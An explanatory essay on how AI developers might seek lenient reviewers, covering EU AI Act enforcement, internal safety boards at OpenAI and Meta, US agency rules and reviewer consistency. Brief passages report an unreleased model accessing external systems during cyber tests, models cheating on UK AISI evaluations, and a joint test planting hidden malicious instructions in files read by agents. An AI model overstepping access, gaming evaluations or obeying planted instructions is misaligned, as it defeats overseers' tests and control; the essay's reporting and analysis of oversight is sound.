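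The Act requires the Commission to adopt common rules on who can join a sandbox, how tests run and what terms apply. The Omnibus added governance to that list. These rules should make the sandboxes more alike, but they must leave countries some flexibility, so differences are likely to remain. The rules must also provide for mutual recognition, which makes a lenient sandbox more valuable.

The Omnibus lets each country decide whether to allow real-world tests, outside a sandbox, of AI in products such as vehicles and machinery. A developer could also choose a country that allows these tests, as Uber went to Arizona. But that country must require a testing plan agreed with an authority and ensure a high level of protection.

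### Disagreements about systems on sale

A developer that benefits from a lenient reviewer may still face a stricter authority after the system goes on sale. Suppose one country's authority finds that the developer's hiring system breaks the Act by unfairly rejecting older applicants. Under Article 79, the authority can order the developer to correct or withdraw the system. If the developer doesn't comply, the authority can ban the system in its own country and must notify the Commission and the other countries.

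The Commission and the other countries then normally have three months to object. If none does, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the system too. If any of them objects, the Commission consults the first country and the developer and decides, normally within six months of the notification. If it upholds the ban, every country must act on it; otherwise, the first country must lift it.

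Any country where the system is on sale can begin this process, whereas EU data protection law gives one country's authority the lead in many cross-border cases. Developers therefore have less to gain from a lenient reviewer at home. But a strict authority must first discover the problem, and by then the system may have rejected thousands of applicants.

The Act lets a national authority temporarily allow a high-risk system before its assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting people's health. Other EU countries and the Commission have 15 days to object, and if any of them does, the Commission decides. The approval applies only in the country that gave it, so a developer can't use it to enter the rest of the EU market.

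### Systems under the AI Office

For some systems, the Omnibus removes the choice of national authority. The AI Office alone supervises an AI system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both. National authorities still supervise some of these systems, including those used in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

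A hiring system's supervisor therefore depends on who made the underlying model. The AI Office supervises a large AI company that builds the system on its own model, while a national authority supervises a startup that builds the same system on that company's model. Because the rule covers corporate groups, the large company can't change its supervisor by moving the hiring system into a subsidiary.

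If a system supervised by the AI Office needs outside assessment, the developer applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The law also lets the Commission withdraw the work immediately if the body does it badly. As in Gujarat's reformed audits, the company under review no longer picks its reviewer. But the developer still pays the body directly, and the law doesn't require the Commission to choose at random. The arrangement will probably cover few systems, mainly biometric ones, because developers assess most other high-risk uses themselves.

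The AI Office can demand information, inspect a company's premises in the EU and impose fines. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask it to investigate. The AI Office then has four months to say that it will act or explain why it won't. If it declines, the national authority can't enforce the Act against the developer on its own, so a lenient AI Office would affect every country.

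The Commission also has sole authority over general-purpose models themselves. The Act doesn't require developers to get its approval before releasing a model, but the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The developer must wait six months after the designation to ask for reconsideration, and must give detailed new reasons. A similar rule for notified bodies would limit repeat applications more clearly than the declaration in Annex VII does.

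### Launching before the deadline

A developer can also delay review by launching early. The high-risk requirements won't apply to a system already on sale when they take effect, unless the developer later significantly changes its design. According to the Omnibus's preamble, lawfully selling a single unit before then exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same.

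A hiring system that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid the self-assessment that a rival released a month later would need. A system intended for public authorities has to comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. Many developers may lose the exemption sooner because they update their systems often, and a significant update ends it. National authorities will have to decide which updates are significant, and a lenient authority could let an old system stay exempt for longer.

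## Choosing a reviewer inside companies and governments

A national authority that decides whether an update is significant also decides whether the updated system needs a new assessment. Companies and government agencies make similar decisions about their own AI systems, often with the help of the people who want to launch them, so a team may be able to avoid a strict reviewer without moving anything to another state or country.

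Suppose the maker of the hiring system has a safety team that reviews new models and a legal team that advises on regulations. The safety team wants a month to test how a new version treats older applicants. The product manager could call the version a routine update, which the product team can release by itself. She could also ask the legal team whether the launch would break any law, then treat a "no" as permission. If company policy lets the product team decide whether the version needs a safety review, she may not have to ask anyone.

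All of these choices can be honest. Most updates are routine, and lawyers are often the right people to interpret a company policy. A company's safety and product teams also ultimately have the same boss, who can order a review. Competing states lack this safeguard, but it doesn't help a company if the boss is the one who wants quick approval.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board

The best-documented dispute of this kind took place at OpenAI. In 2021 the company and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up a process for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. According to Microsoft, the two companies defined capability thresholds that trigger a review, and the board had reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

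With a trigger like this, somebody has to decide whether a modified model needs its own review. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, was a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle much longer documents. A reasonable person could have called it either a new model or an update to one the board had already reviewed.

The dispute is about what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer. According to a 2025 Wall Street Journal account, as summarized in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #12*, Altman told Murati the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't have to go through the joint board. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* adds that the evidence included a screenshot, purportedly from Murati's Slack channel. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had collected such material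 for the company's directors before they briefly removed Altman in November 2023.

Murati gave her account under oath in a video deposition, which lawyers played in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing AI company. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that a lawyer asked whether Altman had told the truth about the legal department's decision, and she answered "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that what Kwon and Altman said was "not the same thing." To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

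Kwon's position is publicly known mainly through other people's accounts. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the statement attributed to the legal team, and Zvi's summary also says the head lawyer denied saying it. Murati's testimony is consistent with both accounts.

Altman has denied, in general terms, that he lied. While cross-examining him, Musk's lawyer named four witnesses, including Murati, who had accused Altman of lying or misleading people (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman replied that he wasn't aware of what they had said but didn't agree. He blamed his removal on miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. His answers leave open whether he remembers the conversation about the model differently or thinks he misunderstood a lawyer.

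OpenAI has pointed to an outside law firm's review of the removal. The published summary found that the removal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" (Fortune, 2024). This finding is about the directors' motives, so it and Murati's account can both be true. The trial didn't settle the matter either. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's change from its original nonprofit form.

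Murati spoke to both men and testified under oath, so her testimony is strong evidence that their accounts differed, though weaker evidence of why. She also now runs a rival company. Tasha McCauley, a former director, also testified that Altman had wrongly claimed the legal department's clearance for GPT-4 Turbo, but she may have learned this from Murati's material. Accounts of what happened next also conflict. Zvi writes of a "decision not to go through the safety board" and calls it "not crazy", but Murati testified that the model did go through the board. Her testimony is better evidence because Zvi was summarizing a newspaper's account.

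According to Murati, the report that the legal department had cleared the model was false, so there was no lenient reviewer. If the department had cleared it, the case would be an example of using one office's opinion to avoid another office's review. Murati could stop the attempt by asking the person who had supposedly given the clearance. She would not have needed to ask if a rule had required the lawyer to send clearances in writing directly to the launch team.

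### Other disputes over the joint board's approval

According to Zvi, the Journal also reports that Altman claimed the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and that Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, found it had approved only one. The complaint is again that someone misreported a reviewer's decision, which is poor evidence that anyone looked for a more lenient reviewer.

In another incident, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the model's general release. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft deployed a version through Bing before the joint board had evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She didn't think this model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company to set strong precedents for more powerful ones. Windows Central reports that Altman attended a board meeting without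 mentioning the test, and that an independent director learned of it from an employee afterward.

The accounts differ on who was responsible. Campbell described a deployment by Microsoft, while according to Zvi's summary, Altman allowed it. Either way, one of the two companies that had created the joint review released the model to users without waiting for that review. Nobody has shown that Microsoft first obtained permission from a more lenient office, so the test looks like a skipped review rather than forum shopping. The distinction hardly matters to users in India, but it changes the remedy. Randomly assigning reviewers would not stop a launch that no reviewer sees, but a technical lock that keeps a model offline until the board signs would.

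### Meta's product risk reviews

At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, the dispute is about a change in the official process. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. Previously, a team generally couldn't release a new feature until risk assessors had approved it. Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision that lists risks and requirements. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met the requirements.

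Human reviewers still examine some projects, for instance when there are new risks or the team asks for their opinion. Meta said that it wanted to streamline decisions, that automation would make low-risk decisions more consistent, and that experts would still assess novel or complex issues. But according to the documents, it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. One former Meta executive told NPR that faster launches with less scrutiny would create higher risks. Meta's Irish headquarters was to keep making decisions about products and user data in the European Union.

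Meta's argument has some force, because reviewers who must approve everything may examine nothing closely. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a year, of which 100 are dangerous. If its experts hurry through all of them, they might catch 70 of the dangerous ones. If they review only 100 changes flagged by a questionnaire, they have more time and might catch 90 percent of the dangerous ones they see. If the flagged changes include 80 of the dangerous ones, the experts catch 72, slightly more than before. If they include only 60, the experts catch 54.

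So the result depends on how well the questionnaire sorts projects, and the product teams supply the answers. A team that wants to launch soon has a reason to describe a new use of personal data as a small extension of an old one. The team might also believe that description, since engineers aren't usually privacy experts. The new process gives teams a chance to avoid strict reviewers, but NPR's reporting doesn't show that any have done so, and Meta's stated reasons for the change don't include wanting more lenient decisions.

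### Reviews in sequence at OpenAI

OpenAI's rules have changed since the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee overseeing safety measures for developing and deploying models. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

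That incident happened before any release, so a review just before launch would have come too late to prevent it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes requiring one review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it moves from staff use to release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

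A model has to pass every review in the sequence, so a product team that fails the release review can't rely on the model's approval for staff use instead. This leaves much less room for forum shopping than requiring only one approval.

A team could still resubmit an unchanged model to the same reviewers until they gave in. It could also describe a new model as a variant of one that had already passed, which would reopen the question that GPT-4 Turbo raised. And if the same group prepares the evidence for every stage, reviewers at every stage could miss the same fault in its tests. OpenAI has described how the process should work, but only a record of refusals and delays could show how often a review has stopped a model.

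A company's rules can also overlap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the EU AI Act, while its older *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. The two may define catastrophic risk differently, and the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on the legal thresholds for computing power, so a model could fall under one and not the other. This would matter only if a team could choose the milder framework instead of satisfying every one that applies, but OpenAI presents the two as complementary.

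### High-impact AI in federal agencies

American government agencies also classify their own AI systems. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for most of them in its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. The memorandum calls an AI use "high-impact" if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. This includes effects on access to jobs, housing and credit, on health, and on critical infrastructure. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. It doesn't cover AI in national security systems.

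For high-impact uses, an agency must at minimum test the system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, and keep humans able to intervene. It must also seek feedback from users and the public and offer a way to appeal. Someone in the agency who didn't work on the system must review the assessment of its effects. If an agency can't meet the requirements and has no waiver, it must stop using the system.

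The agency itself decides whether a use is high-impact, even when the use is on OMB's list. Suppose a department buys the hiring system to sort applications. If the system rejects applicants automatically, its output is clearly a principal basis for the decision. If a personnel officer reads each application and also sees the system's score, the department might conclude that the use isn't high-impact. That conclusion would be fair if officers often disagreed with the score. If they followed it 99 percent of the time, adding the officer would have changed the classification but very few of the decisions about applicants.

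Only the agency's chief AI officer, in coordination with other relevant officials, can waive a minimum practice. The officer must first assess the risks of that particular system and find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can later revoke the waiver. Small, temporary pilots can also go ahead without following all the practices if the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them.

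A program office that wants a waiver therefore can't ask several officials until one agrees, and a waiver in one agency doesn't bind another. But the official who grants waivers is also responsible for promoting AI. When OMB issued the memorandum, the White House described chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates." Unlike many bank supervisors, they don't depend on fees from those they review, but they may still look bad if their agency adopts AI slowly. That could make them lenient even if no program office chose them.

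OMB receives two kinds of record that could help detect leniency. Agencies must track their waivers centrally and report them to OMB. Most agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. The 2025 inventory format has a separate category for uses that an agency presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not, so outsiders can find many of these decisions. The inventory is less useful for systems that an agency never presumed to be high-impact, because nobody had to argue that they were not.

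These rules make it possible for agencies to classify a system leniently. To show that an agency did so, an investigator would need further evidence, such as an early draft that called the system high-impact and a later description that changed the label even though staff used the system the same way. Differing classifications of the same commercial product would not be enough on their own, because two agencies may use it for different things.

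### Sponsors for cloud services

An AI company that sells cloud services to the federal government usually faces another reviewer, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which oversees reviews of how well these services protect government data. An agency therefore learns little from a FedRAMP authorization about whether a hiring system treats older applicants fairly.

Under the traditional route, a company first needs a sponsor, an agency that wants to use the service and is willing to review it. The company can approach any agency. It hires and pays an accredited private assessor to test the service's security. The sponsor studies the results and decides whether to accept the risk of using the service. FedRAMP staff then review the file before other agencies can rely on it.

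The FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022 requires other agencies to presume that the security assessment in an authorized company's file is adequate. Each agency still has to authorize its own use of the service. Under OMB's 2024 rules for the program, an agency can ask for more if it has a demonstrable need for stronger security or finds the file seriously deficient. This limited form of mutual recognition saves a company from repeating the whole assessment for each agency, but an error by the first agency can spread to others.

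A company can choose its sponsor and needs only one to start, so if it knew which agencies asked the fewest questions, it would have a reason to go to them first. But companies have more often complained that they couldn't find any sponsor, since the work takes an agency's security staff months and mostly benefits other agencies. A company with only one willing sponsor can't choose a more lenient one. FedRAMP's own review also limits what a lenient sponsor can let through.

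A redesign called FedRAMP 20x, announced in March 2025, removes the need for a sponsor. Companies in its pilots apply directly to FedRAMP and supply security evidence that computers can check, instead of much of the old written documentation. Later that year the program gave priority to AI services that federal workers would use routinely, such as chatbots.

Without sponsors, a company can't look for a lenient one, but it can still choose a lenient private assessor, whom it pays, where the process requires an assessment. The redesign also makes FedRAMP's own standards more important, because no sponsoring agency has examined the service first. For a small AI company that nobody would sponsor, the new route may make it possible to sell to the government.

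### Telling shopping from opportunity

None of these cases clearly shows someone obtaining approval from a more lenient reviewer. The GPT-4 Turbo dispute comes closest to showing an attempt to avoid a review, if Murati's account is right. The table lists the records that would help settle each case.

| Case | What the evidence supports | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | A disputed claim that lawyers had waived review | The legal department's advice, and any messages asking for it |
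| GPT-4 test in India | A launch before the required review | Messages between OpenAI and Microsoft about whether to wait |
| Meta's risk reviews | An opportunity for teams to avoid human reviewers | Successive drafts of teams' questionnaires |
| OpenAI's staged reviews | Little opportunity, if the company follows its rules | Refusals, resubmissions and decisions to treat a model as a variant |
| Agencies' high-impact decisions | An opportunity to classify a use leniently | Earlier classifications, and how often staff overrule the system |
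| FedRAMP sponsors | An opportunity under the traditional route | The agencies a company approached, and why any of them declined |

As with other reviewers, the order of events is usually the best guide to motive. If a Meta team changed an answer in its questionnaire and its project then no longer required human review, an investigator could check whether the project had changed too. If it hadn't, the team may have been correcting a mistake or trying to avoid the reviewers, and its messages from that day might show which. If one agency declines to sponsor a cloud company and the company finds another sponsor, the first agency's reason also matters, since it may have had no use for the product.

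Companies could also measure what their classifications miss. Meta could have human reviewers assess a random sample of automatically approved projects without knowing the automated decision. The questionnaire is probably sorting projects well if the reviewers would have stopped 1 percent of the sample, but at 15 percent Meta would have a problem, whether the teams had been careless, mistaken or dishonest.

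## Comparing reviewers' decisions and sharing refusals

Rechecking a random sample, as Meta could do with its automatic approvals, is also a way to compare reviewers with each other. Consistency review is the systematic comparison of reviewers' decisions to find and correct unexplained differences. Suppose three agencies approve hiring systems and a central office wants to know whether one of them is lenient. It would need to take five steps:

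1. Collect the decisions and the reasons for them, including test results and applications that developers withdrew.
2. Make the cases comparable, either by grouping similar systems or by having the agencies judge the same ones.
3. Estimate each agency's leniency, with a margin of error.
4. Find the cause of any difference. One agency may use weaker tests, read a rule differently or have too few engineers.
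5. Correct it with clearer guidance, training or a new decision on systems that should not have passed.

### Why raw approval rates mislead

Suppose two agencies are equally strict, each approving 90 percent of safe systems and 10 percent of unsafe ones. The first receives 80 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones and approves 74 of the 100. The second receives 50 of each and approves 50 in total. The 24-point gap in approval rates comes entirely from the mix of applications. Gaps like this are likely when developers choose their reviewer.

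An analyst can adjust only for recorded differences between cases. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* reports that American immigration judges denied asylum to 93 percent of Guatemalans whose best language was Kekchi, but to 57 percent of those who spoke Mam. An analyst who adjusted only for nationality could mistake a judge with many Kekchi-speaking applicants for a strict one.

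Random assignment makes reviewers' decisions comparable by giving each reviewer the same mix of cases on average. Rotation, as with state and federal bank examiners, does the same over time. In double review, two reviewers judge the same file without seeing each other's decision.

### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has tried double review twice. In 2014 its organizers randomly chose about 10 percent of the 1,678 submitted papers and sent each to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyzes the results. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment in 2021, in which the committees didn't know that anyone else was judging the same papers.

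| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

The 2021 figures count 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 27 percent of the remaining papers.

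The 2021 results also show that the acceptance rate depends heavily on the number of approvals required. Each committee accepted about 23 percent of the papers, but 34 percent won approval from at least one committee and 11 percent from both. The conference took a paper if either committee recommended it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. This rule let in 92 extra papers and kept out four. A similar rule for AI would let a second reviewer block a system by identifying a serious fault, but not by being unconvinced.

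Cortes and Lawrence used the 2014 scores to separate leniency from other causes of disagreement. Their model divides each score into the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's habit of scoring high or low, and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The habit accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in scores, while quality and particular opinions account for about 46 percent each. If AI reviewers were similar, a refused developer would gain more from another opinion than from finding a generally lenient reviewer. Training reviewers to use the same scale would also remove only a small part of the disagreement.

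After the 2021 experiment, the organizers asked senior committee members about papers the committees had disagreed on. In 48 percent of responses, the member said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In another 45 percent, the member stood by the committee's decision. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Clearer guidance might help with borderline papers but wouldn't help a committee notice an incorrect proof.

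Judging research papers differs from judging safety, since a paper also has to be interesting. But reviewers in the 2021 experiment could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review, which is closer to AI oversight. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. We would expect fewer than one by chance, so the two sets agreed more than if they had flagged papers at random, though they still flagged mostly different papers.

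Double review added about 10 percent to NeurIPS's workload in 2021. To avoid this extra work, *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates disagreement from the ordinary review scores at another conference, ICLR. Its simulation closely matched the 23 percent disagreement rate that NeurIPS measured in 2021. The method needs several scores for each paper, and a regulator won't have several scores for an AI system if only one reviewer handles it.

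### Judges who hear disability and asylum claims

When the Social Security Administration refuses someone disability benefits, the person can eventually ask for a hearing before one of the agency's judges. The agency generally assigns these cases in rotation, so claimants can't choose a generous judge. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) analyzed about 3.3 million decisions from 2007 to 2015 and found a gap of 55 percentage points between the approval rates of judges near the top and bottom of the range. After GAO adjusted for differences such as age and type of impairment, a typical claimant still had an 88 percent chance of benefits with a generous judge and a 42 percent chance with a strict one. GAO had no measure of how severe each impairment was, but rotation makes it unlikely that severity explains a gap this large.

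Asylum decisions vary too. After similar adjustments, GAO estimated that a typical applicant's chance of asylum differed by 29 or 38 percentage points between judges, depending on the type of application. In the San Francisco immigration court, one judge denied 1.3 percent of asylum claims over six years and another denied 91.6 percent (TRAC, 2024). Those rates aren't adjusted for differences between cases, so they are probably weaker evidence of leniency than GAO's estimates.

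Random assignment keeps applicants from exploiting these differences, but it leaves each applicant's result partly to luck.

### What quality review changed

In 2011 the Social Security Administration began checking a random sample of its judges' approvals. The adjusted gap between generous and strict judges narrowed only slightly, from 50 points in 2007 to 45 in 2015. Officials credited the checks and better training, but GAO couldn't tell whether the change was more than chance. The average approval rate fell much more, from 70 percent in 2008 to 55 percent in 2015, which may be because judges became stricter or received weaker claims.

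The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) later found a similar pattern. The number of judges who approved more than 70 percent of claims fell by two thirds between 2010 and 2023, but judges' approval rates in 2023 still ranged from 6 to 95 percent. In one office, a judge with a 91 percent rate worked alongside one with a 21 percent rate.

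The inspector general's office examined the 24 judges with the most extreme rates. For most of them, the agency's appeals body agreed with more than 70 percent of the decisions it reviewed, and the office concluded that an extreme rate doesn't by itself show that a judge is wrong. That is true, but the appeals body checks only whether substantial evidence supports a decision and whether the judge made a legal error or abused their discretion. Two judges could reach opposite decisions on a borderline claim and both pass. The appeals body had also reviewed as few as two decisions from some of these judges.

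Evidence from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, is more discouraging. For nearly 15 years, staff lawyers checked a random 5 to 10 percent of the board's draft decisions and told judges about legal errors before the decisions became final. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) examined nearly 600,000 cases and found that the checks had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. The researchers attribute this to the board's measure of accuracy, which worked against correcting errors. An agency has little reason to want thorough checks if it looks better when they find fewer mistakes.

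The board reported 94 percent accuracy for 2018, but SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* disputes that figure. GAO later found that the board still hadn't fully assessed why common errors occurred, which would make it hard to choose the right correction.

### How many decisions a comparison needs

These agencies decide enough cases to compare their judges, but AI reviewers don't. Suppose one reviewer approves 70 percent of systems and another approves 85 percent of comparable ones. A regulator wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and only a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the reviewers are equally lenient. It can use a standard formula, given by Select Statistics:

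Cases per reviewer = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ (0.85 − 0.70)² ≈ 118

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much the two approval rates vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, smaller gaps need many more cases. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power* gives 64 cases per reviewer to distinguish approval rates of 70 and 90 percent, and 295 for 70 and 80 percent.

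No government body tests nearly 118 leading AI models in a year. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI testing body, had done more than 40 evaluations in total. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that Britain's AI Security Institute tested over 30 models in its first two years. Neither body approves models for sale. A reviewer that decided 20 cases a year would need almost six years to reach 118, and its staff and tests would probably have changed by then.

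In a small sample, the stricter reviewer can easily look like the more lenient one. If each of the two reviewers decided only ten cases, the stricter one would approve at least as many as the other about 29 percent of the time.

Having both reviewers judge the same files can reduce the number of cases needed to detect a difference in leniency. Suppose the lenient reviewer approves everything the strict one does, plus another 15 percent of the files. Six disagreements in the same direction would be good evidence that one reviewer is more lenient, because six disagreements between equally lenient reviewers would all go the same way only about 3 percent of the time. Both reviewers would need to judge about 52 files for an 80 percent chance of at least six disagreements, which would take more than two years at 20 files a year. But the regulator could investigate the first disagreement immediately,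 since both reviewers had the same file and at least one may have missed something.

### Comparing AI reviewers on the same system

A second review can find many problems that the first one missed. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of AI tools used in hiring, and a city agency enforces it. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of that enforcement. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the agency had missed, while the agency had found only one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and its compliance reviews inaccurate. Some of the 17 may turn out not to be violations, but the gap is too large to ignore, even with so few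 companies.

Reviewers can also run the same test on the same model. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, which anyone can download, on grade-school math problems. Singapore's institute first got 89.9 percent, the British 94.8 and the American 96.4, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). If the passing mark had been 92 percent, the model would have failed only in Singapore, and Singapore's institute could have looked stricter than the others. The institutes shared their code and records and traced the gap to technical causes, namely limits on answer length and how their software read the answers. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2 percent.

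The institutes' scores on a reading test differed for another reason. The American institute spent more time improving its instructions to the model and got 82.7 percent, while the British institute got 73.3 percent. Such differences in effort matter more in tests for dangerous abilities, because a reviewer that tries less hard to bring out an ability may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't have it.

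Reviewers can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of AI agents by institutes from several countries. In some tests, a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. The agent failed if it obeyed that instruction or if it refused the user's harmless request. The main measure of disagreement between human and AI judges compared only pass and fail, so it would count two judges as agreeing even if they failed the agent for opposite reasons. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) warn that human and automated evaluations may also be inconsistent because of differing opinions about a task and its context. If every reviewer had to record which fault it found and how serious the fault was, these differences would be visible.

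To compare such reasons, outsiders also need to know what standard each reviewer applied. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models, but it had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Reviewers should also record their own conclusions before they confer. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of the model Kimi K3. A joint assessment can make good use of scarce experts, but a shared conclusion doesn't show whether the reviewers would have agreed independently.

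### A register of refusals

Consistency review may take years to identify a lenient reviewer. A shared register of refusals could help with repeat applications right away. The EU AI Act's duty to share refusals and the notices that American banks send before changing charters are partial versions of this. A fuller register would record:

- the developer, its affiliates and anyone applying on its behalf
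- the system's intended use and exact version, with a digital fingerprint of the model file
- the reviewer, the filing date and the result, including withdrawal
- the tests the reviewer ran and the fault that led to a refusal
- what the developer has changed since

Before deciding on an application, a reviewer would search the register. If it found an earlier refusal, it would test for the recorded fault and ask what the developer had changed. It could still approve an unchanged system, but it would have to explain in writing why it disagreed. Even slight retraining changes a model's fingerprint, so developers would also have to declare earlier applications and face a penalty for hiding them.

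The benefit depends on how much later reviewers learn from the entries. In the earlier example, three reviewers who each wrongly approve 10 percent of unsafe systems together let 27 percent through. If the register cut the chance of a wrong approval to 2 percent for the second and third reviewers, the total would fall to 14 percent. Most of that is the first reviewer's 10 percent, which a register of refusals can't reduce.

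The register would also show how often developers reapply, which the FDA couldn't measure when it dropped its plan for disclosure to ethics boards.

Developers could reasonably object that an entry might expose trade secrets or reveal an unreleased product. NIST says that developers often provide CAISI with models that have reduced or no safeguards, and a full account of a test on one of these models could help an attacker. The register could name only the type of fault, leave the details with the original reviewer, and show each entry only to reviewers handling a related application. The public could still see yearly totals for each reviewer. Even so, a developer that submits models voluntarily might stop if every other reviewer it applied to would see a bad result.

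Another risk is that later reviewers will copy an early mistake. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomized trial with 133 novice reviewers and 19 research papers. Reviewers who learned that another venue had already rejected a paper scored it 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than reviewers who did not. More experienced reviewers might react less, and a reviewer who knew the reasons for a rejection could check them.

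In the same example, a second reviewer that copied every refusal would stop 18 unsafe systems but also block 72 safe ones. To avoid this, the second reviewer could record a provisional decision before opening the register. It would then run any tests it had missed and explain whether the results changed its decision.

Developers might also withdraw applications that seem likely to fail. Authors in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment could likewise withdraw papers after seeing their first reviews, and those whose papers went to one committee were 45 percent more likely to do so than those whose papers went to two. Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect this is because the second group had two chances of acceptance. The register should therefore open an entry when a developer files, and the reviewer should note any concerns if the developer withdraws. Developers could still ask reviewers informally for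 their views before filing. To catch that, reviewers would have to record substantial meetings about a particular system, which might discourage useful early advice.

### When reviewers agree and are wrong

If all three agencies in the hiring example were equally lenient, consistency review would find nothing to correct. It could also do harm by pushing a strict agency toward two lenient ones. Cortes and Lawrence make a similar point about conferences. If two committees chose papers by counting each paper's references, they would agree but choose badly.

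Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores with later citations. Among the 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, scores and citations had almost no relationship. Among rejected papers, higher scores went with more citations, so reviewers seem to have been better at recognizing weak work than at ranking strong work. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and accepted papers' scores may have been too similar for a clear relationship to appear.

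AI reviewers who share a test can all be wrong because of the test. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber abilities. If a model cheats the same way wherever it takes a test, reviewers in two countries could get identical scores that overstate what the model can do.

A regulator therefore needs to compare decisions with what happens afterward. For hiring systems, it could retest approved systems on recent applicants and count complaints per applicant screened, since a widely used system will draw more complaints even if it is no worse than others. Systems that one reviewer refused and another approved would be especially useful to follow. If they caused more harm than other approved systems, the stricter reviewer was probably right more often, as later bank failures suggested about the harsher examiners.

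Incident counts work poorly for rare disasters and can't show whether a refused system would have been safe. To address both problems, a regulator could give reviewers test systems whose faults it knows, much as GAO's investigators sent ethics boards a plan for a fictitious surgical gel. The regulator should include some safe systems, or a reviewer that refused everything would get a perfect score. The test systems would also have to look like ordinary applications, because reviewers who recognize a test may take more care than usual.

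## Escalating decisions to a central body

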